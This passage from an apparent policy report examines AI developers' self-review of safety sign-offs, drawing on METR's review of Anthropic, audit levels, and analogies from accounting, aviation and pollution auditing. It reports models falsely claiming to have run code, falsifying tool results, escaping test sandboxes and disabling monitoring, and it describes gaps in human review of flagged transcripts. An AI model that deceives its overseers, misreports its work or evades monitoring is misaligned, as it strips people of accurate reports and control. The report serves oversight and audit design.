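Five of the 16 chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

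| | Less than a 50% chance | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) considered this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it listed the error as a significant issue in the first version of its review. It dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR notes that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model did disclose that five people had initially answered differently.

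The follow-up went in only one direction. Anthropic questioned the employees whose answers implied a higher risk and, from METR's account, left the other 11 answers alone. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the 16 really think the model could replace a researcher and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. One of the four then ticks the low answer and three of the 12 tick a higher one, so the survey shows six higher answers. Following up with those six corrects three mistakes and leaves three. The true number is four, but nobody asks the person who ticked the low answer by mistake. Even without any pressure, a one-sided follow-up can only lower the count. (METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.)

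The answer options are a bigger problem. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would have ticked the same box as if they had all thought the chance was 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated both the wording and the small sample as minor issues. Even a random sample of 16 would have about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of missing a view held by 10% of staff.

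METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The survey result could therefore have been correct even if the survey was not good evidence for it. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing any researcher, so respondents could truthfully answer "No" to the survey question even if the danger were present.

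Asking more people doesn't necessarily make their estimates more accurate. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. METR later collected a 12-fold figure from users of the newest internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The rise could be informative even if every figure is too high, as long as people exaggerate by the same factor each time. Checking that would require a measure of their output that doesn't depend on their opinions.

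### Two answers about the same threshold

Anthropic has since changed its threshold for the automation of AI research. The updated one, listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026), concerns AI speeding up research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve, or to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. If those steps aren't ready, Anthropic therefore has a reason not to admit that it has reached the threshold.

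| Date in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic doesn't believe that its models have reached the threshold |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it in July |
| November 9 | Anthropic doesn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met it |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met it |

The last two rows come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which argues that both can be true. The November 9 system card covers one model and calls its assessment "uncertain". In the November 10 amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic based its judgement on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An auditor should still be wary of this split, because a company that does its research with unreleased models could truthfully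 write "threshold not met" in the system card of every model it sells.

The evidence is also very close to the threshold. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October, but the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If doubling means one extra year of progress per year, AI contributed about 0.8 of that year, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times, slightly under the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless wrote that, from her reading of the report and the framework, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

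That range is too wide for Anthropic to prove that it is below the threshold or for anyone else to prove that it is above, so the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that reviews itself can choose who has that burden, and an auditor should ask it to write down its choice before the data arrive.

It is hard to tell how much self-interest influenced Anthropic's answers. The August judgement suited the company, but it had invited METR to examine that judgement, shared more than METR expected, and ruled against itself in November, five days after METR published. Disclosing the threshold to investors also reduced Anthropic's legal risk, so the November judgement is only partial evidence of candour.

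The company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of its co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He presumably knows the research well and has a lot to lose if the company does badly. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

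### An index rated by Anthropic's own models

In September, Anthropic started publishing the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL3 or above for more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

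The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. Epoch AI called this a first attempt that might misdescribe or omit some tasks. Anthropic had its own models rate the work. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor key measurements.

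The direction of any bias is unclear, because a high figure helps advertise the product but also suggests that the company is close to a dangerous threshold. A change of rater would matter more than a constant bias. If the model that rated August's work was more generous than the one that rated February's, some of the rise would be due to the rater. Anthropic could rule this out by having the same model version rate the work from both months.

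People could also rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 tasks, an estimate of 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points (1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200)). That is precise enough to confirm a rise from under 1% to 26%, but not a later rise to 29%.

The August risk report's chapter on whether the company's models might be misaligned includes a stranger form of self-review, a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude's approval should count for very little, since a misaligned model might approve a flawed assessment and even a well-behaved one might make the same mistakes as the assessment's authors. Its objections are more useful, because people can check them whether or not the model is misaligned.

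### Companies that grade their financial controls

Accounting has the best data on how often people admit a fault when they review their own work. Under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American listed companies must judge each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. They must disclose any material weakness, meaning a fault that could plausibly let a serious error into the accounts.

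*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported a weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time.

The two-thirds figure doesn't show how many companies conceal weaknesses, because the sample contains only companies whose accounts contained errors, and some managers may have discovered the weakness only when they discovered the error. Many of these companies' outside auditors had also attested to the controls, so the failure wasn't the managers' alone. But the pattern fits the argument against self-review. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to admit a weakness, as expected if signers respond to incentives. Companies with a new auditor or new managers were more likely to admit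 one, perhaps because newcomers have no old decisions to defend and notice things that others have stopped seeing.

Companies may not have benefited from admitting weak controls. In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found that lawsuits and management changes after a correction were more common at companies that had admitted the weaknesses beforehand. An admission makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know about them.

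Smaller listed companies don't need an auditor to attest to their internal controls, so they can rely on their managers' judgement alone. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied these companies from 2007 to 2014 and found signs that some had reported effective controls they didn't have. They estimated that the exemption saved the companies about $388 million in audit fees. But they also estimated that companies that didn't fix their weaknesses lost $719 million in earnings, and that $935 million of falls in market value were delayed. The last two estimates depend on a statistical prediction of which companies had hidden weaknesses, so they are much less certain than the fee savings.

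Like the exempt companies, an AI company without an outside reviewer has nobody else attesting to its claims. But its past statements are harder to check. When a company corrects its accounts, it reveals that something was wrong, whereas a skipped evaluation may never come to light if the model causes no harm.

### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve the company's work on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and are supposed to represent the FAA when they sign, but Boeing pays them.

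Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft included results from a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the 737 MAX. Among the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived "potential undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

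The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that 39% of these employees approved something they shouldn't have, or that pressure caused the crashes. But Boeing ran the survey itself and had no reason to exaggerate the problem. Any employees who were afraid to report pressure may also have been afraid to mention it in a company survey, so the true share may have been higher. In 2021, the FAA questioned a small sample of these employees, and about a third also described pressure or interference.

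Boeing later changed who managed them. An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported in February 2024 that the change had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that some remained, particularly through decisions about pay and the order of furloughs. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently.

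For Larkfield, this suggests asking who sets Adeyemi's pay. Entry 8 records only that Adeyemi took no part in the testing. If Brandt decides Adeyemi's bonus, Adeyemi could have a good reason not to delay the launch even if the entry is true. The pressure could be stronger at an AI company than at Boeing, because Boeing's authorised employees have a duty to a regulator that can withdraw their authority, while Adeyemi answers only to Larkfield.

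A regulator can also delegate only some certifications, as the FAA has done. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft and issued them itself. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue them again, but only in alternate weeks. A difference between the faults found in Boeing's weeks and those found in the FAA's weeks would suggest that one of them was less strict. AI companies release too few models to alternate certifiers from one release to the next. But a separate team could certify seven of Larkfield's 14 evaluations, chosen at random after the tests, and compare its findings with those of Moreau's team.

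### Sign-offs drafted by AI agents

An AI agent can now run an evaluation, read the logs and draft the form, so Moreau only has to sign it. The agent is then reporting on its own work, as the engineer used to.

Language models sometimes report steps they didn't take. In April 2025, the research nonprofit Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and defended the claim when challenged. That August, OpenAI reported that about 4.8% of o3's responses in a sample resembling ordinary use were deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5. These percentages are only a rough guide to how often a model invents a check, because they include other kinds of deception and were produced by an automated monitor.

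The rates were far higher when the task was impossible. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes falsified the results of tools that failed or behaved unexpectedly. Honest answers on the form matter most in these situations, because entry 2 should reveal that an evaluation crashed.

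None of these results measures how often today's agents write false entries in safety sign-offs, and nobody appears to have published that figure. Newer models may write far fewer. But they also work for longer without a person watching, which gives them more steps to report and makes each report harder to check.

A company can avoid much of the problem by not asking the agent to report facts that software already records. The test program can fill in the number of completed evaluations, the build and the dates. The agent can draft the explanations and link each claim to a log file, and an ordinary program can check that the file exists and contains the stated result. Moreau then only has to judge whether the explanations make sense, a task small enough to do properly.

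Having a second agent review the form helps less if both agents use the same model. Suppose each overlooks 10% of false entries. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they overlook the same entries, 10% still do, and the record of a second review may falsely reassure readers. Using a different model may reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar data could still miss some of the same entries.

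Companies can't do without automated review at the scale of current AI research. According to Raj, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents working at any given time on its most-used internal platform in August. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people received about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000. If the company attested that it monitors all its agents, that would be true in the sense that software examines their actions, but a reader would be badly mistaken to think that a person looks at every suspicious transcript. An auditor should therefore have people read a random sample of the cases that the software did not pass on.

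### Dividing the work inside a company

Accountants have long reduced the danger of self-review by splitting up jobs. The employee who approves a payment shouldn't also make it and record it, because then one person could steal money and hide the theft. With the jobs separated, two people would have to conspire. Larkfield could separate its safety work in a similar way:

| Job | Who does it now | A safer arrangement |
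|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Moreau's team | No change |
| Keep the output | Moreau's team | A team that Moreau doesn't manage |
| Review the results | Adeyemi | Adeyemi, with pay set by neither Moreau nor Brandt |
| Approve the release | Brandt, who runs deployment | Brandt and somebody with no launch target, either of whom can stop it |

Moreau prepares the form and Brandt approves it, but Brandt wants the release at least as much as Moreau does, and two people with the same interest don't check each other very well. The form should at least state what each person examined. If a small company has only three or four people who understand the tests, it can't separate every job. It should probably separate the storage of the output first, because that requires no expertise in evaluations.

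Internal auditors are employees who check how well the rest of the company follows its rules. Under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to the board, and auditors shouldn't audit an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies need such a team, partly because boards otherwise depend on managers for information about risk. The internal teams that companies promised to form under the White House accord could do this job if they report to the board committee. If they report to the head of deployment, they would be in much the same position as Adeyemi.

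Internal auditors still depend on the company for their careers, so they can't replace outside reviewers, although the company pays many of those reviewers too. But internal auditors are there all year, and can arrive unannounced during an evaluation and see confidential logs without weeks of negotiation.

Recorded dissent helps when the people who know about a problem can't stop the release. NASA's rules give staff who disagree with a decision three options: accept it, disagree but support it, or disagree and appeal to a higher level. Entry 8 on Larkfield's form records only that Adeyemi read the results, which would be true even if Adeyemi thought the model was dangerous. Adding NASA's three options to the form would take one line.

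Companies may resist this because a written objection could later appear in court. Employees may too, if they expect Brandt to remember who objected. A long run of empty dissent lines would therefore need the same follow-up as a long run of "None" in entry 9. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see Moreau's, so the company has a record of how often the two judgements differ.

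The same rule would have improved Anthropic's survey. Five of the 16 employees surveyed gave an inconvenient first answer, which the public knows because the company disclosed it. A company that runs a similar survey should lock the first answers before anyone discusses them, then question people who answered either way and publish both sets of results.

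## Outside reviewers, penalties and whistleblowers

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object to depending on companies for such disclosures. They think no independent institution would have discovered this summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies disclosed some of their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, so this claim goes slightly too far. But unlike an attack on somebody else's machines, an evaluation that Larkfield skips leaves no traces outside Larkfield.

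Outside review and whistleblowing make it more likely that someone will notice the gap. Penalties give the company more to lose from it, and an honesty oath is meant to make Moreau less willing to sign a false form.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. The third column of this table applies their descriptions to Larkfield, and the costs are their very uncertain estimates.

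| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could catch at Larkfield | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says and writes | A filter that plainly fails, or a form that clashes with the framework | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | A skipped evaluation, if it is in the sample | $1 million or more |
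| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | An alarming evaluation left off the form | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | A planned deception by the whole company | Several million dollars a year |

In an AAL-1 audit, a small team typically spends a few weeks testing the model and reading a limited set of internal documents. The team would probably accept Moreau's "All 14 complete" even if one evaluation had crashed. It might discover a dangerous ability that Larkfield had missed, which would be valuable, but that discovery wouldn't show whether Larkfield had done the work listed on its form.

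AAL-2 is the lowest level that deals directly with checkbox compliance. Over several months, the auditors read release checklists and decision records, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the company's evaluations to see whether they took place as described. If they repeated four of Larkfield's 14, they would have a 29% chance of including the one that crashed. They would be certain to include it if they opened the saved output of all 14, which takes much less work than rerunning them.

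At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and can examine any system or decision. They also use compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company used with the work it reported, much like checking Larkfield's computing bill for missing evaluations. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, so this level adds unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, and several audit teams that share no staff or tools. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on how arms-control treaties are verified.

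They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

An accurate audit of one model or process can still mislead readers if they take it as a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor could confirm every entry for build 7 while Larkfield's engineers were using a more capable, unreleased model with no safeguards. The audit report should therefore list the systems that the auditor didn't examine.

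### Who could do the review

No existing type of firm has every skill that a compliance review needs. Homewood and colleagues compared six types in 2025 and rated them on five criteria, of which three matter most here:

| Type of firm | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firm | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firm | High | Low | Medium |
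| Consulting firm | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firm | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firm | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firm | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Evaluation firms include METR, which has since gained some of the experience it lacked by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The AI audit firms mostly check products built on models, such as hiring tools, and have less experience with the companies that train the models.

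Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. At Larkfield, the accountants could check who approved what and when, while the evaluators judged whether the test output was real. But each firm may assume the other is responsible for a borderline entry, such as the capability threshold in entry 6, so the contract should make one firm responsible for the overall result.

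Companies tend to want a reputable auditor, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations, but staff at Deloitte's Canadian firm still backdated their own sign-offs. Auditors also want to keep large clients, and a small evaluation firm that earns half its income from one developer may find it even harder to deliver bad news. When a law firm does the review, attorney-client privilege can protect the findings, which may encourage staff to speak freely but also helps the company keep an embarrassing result secret.

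Outside review can also become checkbox compliance. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces that a review took place, publishes nothing else, and doesn't delay any release because of the findings. Larkfield could then add "Independent review completed" to its form as entry 13, and the entry would be true even if the reviewer had found half the other entries false. In the more ambitious versions, the company publishes at least the overall result and delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

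Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, so reviews may improve behaviour before anyone reads the findings. That research didn't involve AI developers, and an employee who expects an audit may also put more effort into the paperwork.

### Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators

Most American AI developers can still decide whether to have an audit. In September 2026, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register from January 2029. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years and can't evaluate their own earlier work. They can't assign an audit to anyone who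 had material responsibility for the same subject at the company during the previous 12 months. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

Illinois goes further and will require audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers who report to federal officials, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Because the bill would also limit what states can demand, it might replace the Illinois audits.

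Under Europe's Code of Practice, developers of models with systemic risk need to give external evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, 2026). Miles Brundage, who runs a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, told the magazine that pressure could also come from customers, insurers and investors who refuse to rely on a developer's word. For instance, a hospital that buys Larkfield 3 could require an AAL-2 audit in the contract.

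"Audit" and "verification" can mean different things in these plans. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer for Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the model legislation, describes independent verification as a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. A crash test could show that Larkfield's filter is weak, but it wouldn't show whether Adeyemi read the test results. A legislature that wants to find unsupported entries has to ask explicitly for an audit of whether companies kept their word.

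Embedded evaluators could do both, because they work inside the company for long periods. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Newsom's order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers at AI companies, according to Mondaq.

As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published full terms for what these evaluators may open, copy or report. METR's projects at Anthropic show that a company can give reviewers wide access to transcripts and staff but still redact much of their evidence before publication. OpenAI let outside groups investigate the Hugging Face attack, but investigating one known incident is much narrower than having open-ended permission to investigate.

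The missing terms matter more than the fact that the evaluators work on site. If the evaluators have to request each file, the company can see what they suspect. If they can't examine unreleased models, they may miss the most capable ones. And if the company has the final say on publication, the evaluators can warn its directors but may not be able to warn anyone else.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

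The best experiment on who should choose and pay an auditor took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions, and the plants used to choose and pay these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator for two years to test a different system on 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

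About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the experiment changed the auditors' incentives:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers who didn't work for the auditor repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed about 88% of the plants over the limit (52 out of 59). Their reported readings often fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that the digit and distribution tests for suspicious data could also have detected.

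Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that false reports under the old system were due more to incentives than to a shortage of honest auditors.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This drop is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions. The result suggests that better audits can reduce pollution as well as improve reports.

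The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Inspecting more often is no substitute for these changes. In a companion experiment in the same state, the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants, but compliance rose only slightly because the usual inspections had already targeted the most extreme polluters.

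Repeat checks would be the easiest to apply to AI. A second team could rerun four of Larkfield's evaluations on the frozen build and compare the scores, just as the engineers in Gujarat returned to a chimney. It couldn't repeat Adeyemi's reading on November 9, so entries about what people did would still have to be checked through records or interviews. Assigning auditors at random is harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model and a developer would have to trust all of them with its secrets. But even with only two approved auditors, choosing between them at random would stop the developer from dropping the stricter one.

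### Credit ratings and competing AI auditors

Under many American proposals, the government would set safety goals and license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO, an arrangement that Gujarat's experiment removed.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The government certified these agencies too, but any penalty was years away and too small to threaten them, while refusing business would have lost them customers immediately. Scholl expects IVOs to meet the legal minimum and otherwise compete on speed and price.

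Defenders of IVOs agree that the danger exists but think a licence can contain it. Fathom argues that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, and that the FRONTIER Act would hold them and the developers to the same public standard. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that participation shouldn't be optional where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive market is better suited to the voluntary tier.

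Compulsory audits stop a developer from escaping a strict auditor by having no audit, but the developer can still look for a lenient one. Accountability for outcomes is also weak when the outcome is a rare disaster. An IVO could approve 50 careless releases without incident and appear to have an excellent record, and by the time a careless release caused serious harm, licensing would have failed to prevent it. Regulators would need to judge IVOs on something more frequent, such as how often repeat checks contradict their findings.

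Auditors could be assigned at random, as in Gujarat, but Scholl points out that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs invent better tests. That competition matters more for AI than for smoke, because engineers already knew how to measure particulates. Random assignment and competition may be compatible if auditors compete for accuracy bonuses instead of clients. An auditor that developed a better way to find hidden faults would then earn more, without having to please the companies it audited.

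Tech Policy Press published a plan for a central fund that would choose and pay assessors, partly with money from companies. AI Frontiers published an argument for compulsory liability insurance instead, on the grounds that an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurers would therefore have a strong reason to check a developer's claims about common, insurable harms. The incentive would be weaker for a catastrophe larger than the insurer could pay for, because a bankrupt insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

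### Honesty oaths

Moreau's declaration in entry 11 is free, so it would be worth improving if a better version made people more honest. Signing at the top of a form doesn't seem to do this, but a promise about the task itself might.

Zickfeld and colleagues tested whether honesty oaths reduce lying in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Their 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they reported income, paid tax on it, and could keep more money by lying. Some took no oath, and the rest took one of 21 oaths that researchers had proposed and selected.

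Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved tax evasion. If none of the oaths had any effect, about one would have passed the usual statistical test by chance, so ten is a convincing result. Oaths that named the specific behaviour, such as reporting one's income honestly, tended to do better than general appeals to honesty. Experts predicted the effects better than laypeople, but neither group identified the best oaths in advance.

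For Larkfield, this suggests replacing "The entries above are accurate and complete" with a promise that the engineer makes before testing: "I will mark an evaluation complete only if I have seen an answer to every question." The promise makes the required behaviour clear, which could also prevent some honest mistakes.

An oath's effect on sign-offs is uncertain. Participants made a few decisions for small sums, whereas an engineer may repeat the same oath for every release until it becomes a formality. An engineer who fears delaying a launch has more at stake than the participants did. Moreau also wouldn't learn from an oath that a test had crashed. An oath takes little effort to try, but a company shouldn't give up any outside checks in return.

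### Fines under SB 53

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The penalty can apply to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement the law prohibits, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. New York's law will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

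These sums are small for the companies concerned. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of just over $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of its revenue. The maximum fine is also roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. If a company saw a 10% chance that anyone would discover a skipped evaluation, its expected fine would be at most $100,000, which may be much less than the cost of delaying a release by a week.

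A company could face several penalties at once, and no court has yet shown how it would count them. Customers and investors might also react more strongly than the fine alone would suggest. Still, in this calculation, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% increases the expected fine as much as raising the maximum to $5 million.

### Georgia Tech's cybersecurity score

The closest legal precedent for a false self-assessment comes from American defence contracting. Contractors that hold sensitive information must score their own cybersecurity against 110 requirements and send the result to the Department of Defense. In December 2020, Georgia Tech and an affiliated corporation submitted a score of 98 for the university's campus.

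The US government alleged that the score was false because it applied to a "fictitious" environment, as Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system. It also alleged that a laboratory with defence contracts had failed to install or run antivirus software. Georgia Tech disputed the claims, arguing that the research didn't need these protections. In September 2025, the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle the case, with no finding of liability.

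A form with that score could have passed every internal-consistency test, because a fictitious system can have consistent security settings. To find the problem, an outsider would have had to ask which computers the score described. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity compliance team, who already knew the answer, brought the case.

They sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of what it recovers. The two received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement. The law covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies, so "I didn't check" isn't a safe defence for someone in Brandt's position. An AI company that won a government contract with a false safety statement could face a similar case, but a false system card for ordinary customers would usually fall outside this law.

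### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them robustly. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

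The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state attributes to an admission by the company. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents. It makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court appears to have ruled on them by early December.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office.

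The point about other labs is relevant to whether the suit is fair, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. OpenAI could also argue that its environment was sealed as far as anyone knew, since the agents used a previously unknown vulnerability. The state answers this in part by alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped.

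"Ignored" and "missed" describe different failures. An engineer who dismissed an alert would have known that the assurance about isolation was doubtful, while one who never saw the alert could have repeated the assurance honestly. The alert logs and staff messages from those weeks could help show which happened, and whether OpenAI's monitoring matched its public statements. According to the Associated Press, the state also says that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a statement that OpenAI monitors its agents could have been true when written and later become false without anybody noticing.

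California's unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but one misleading statement to many customers may count as many violations. With 100,000 customers, the theoretical total would be $250 million, although judges have discretion over the amount. The state is also seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, which might matter more to the company than any fine.

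Other states besides California also treat safety claims as a consumer matter. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. The states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. The suits concern the product rather than internal testing, but they use the same idea that a company can be liable for safety claims it couldn't support.

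### Honest forms or vaguer ones

A company that fears such lawsuits can check its statements more carefully or, more easily, make them too vague to disprove. SB 53 also tempts companies to promise less, because it penalises a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company decide how much to promise in it.

Evidence from accounting gives this worry some support. Rice, Weber and Wu found that the lawsuits they studied were more common at companies that had admitted their weak controls. A manager who knows this has a reason to stay quiet about a borderline weakness.

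In the Georgia Tech case, the contractor couldn't answer vaguely because the government required a number. Liability therefore seems more likely to produce honest answers when someone outside the company asks a specific, factual question. A regulator could require Larkfield to state how many evaluations its framework listed, how many finished, and on which build. It could also penalise leaving out a failed test as heavily as lying about one, and reduce the penalty for a company that corrects its own mistake before anyone else finds it.

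Precise questions won't help with whether a model is "safe enough", because that is a judgement. Heavy penalties for a wrong judgement would encourage companies to choose evaluators who rarely express doubt. It would be better to penalise false statements of fact, and to ask for the reasoning behind judgements without punishing every mistake in them.

The OpenAI case may provide some evidence. Reuters reports that in September, before the suit, the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If its next few system cards contain fewer dates, counts and named tests than those from before November, that would suggest the suit had made it more guarded. Researchers would need to compare OpenAI's cards with other companies' cards, since all developers might be changing their habits for unrelated reasons.

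### What insiders can reveal

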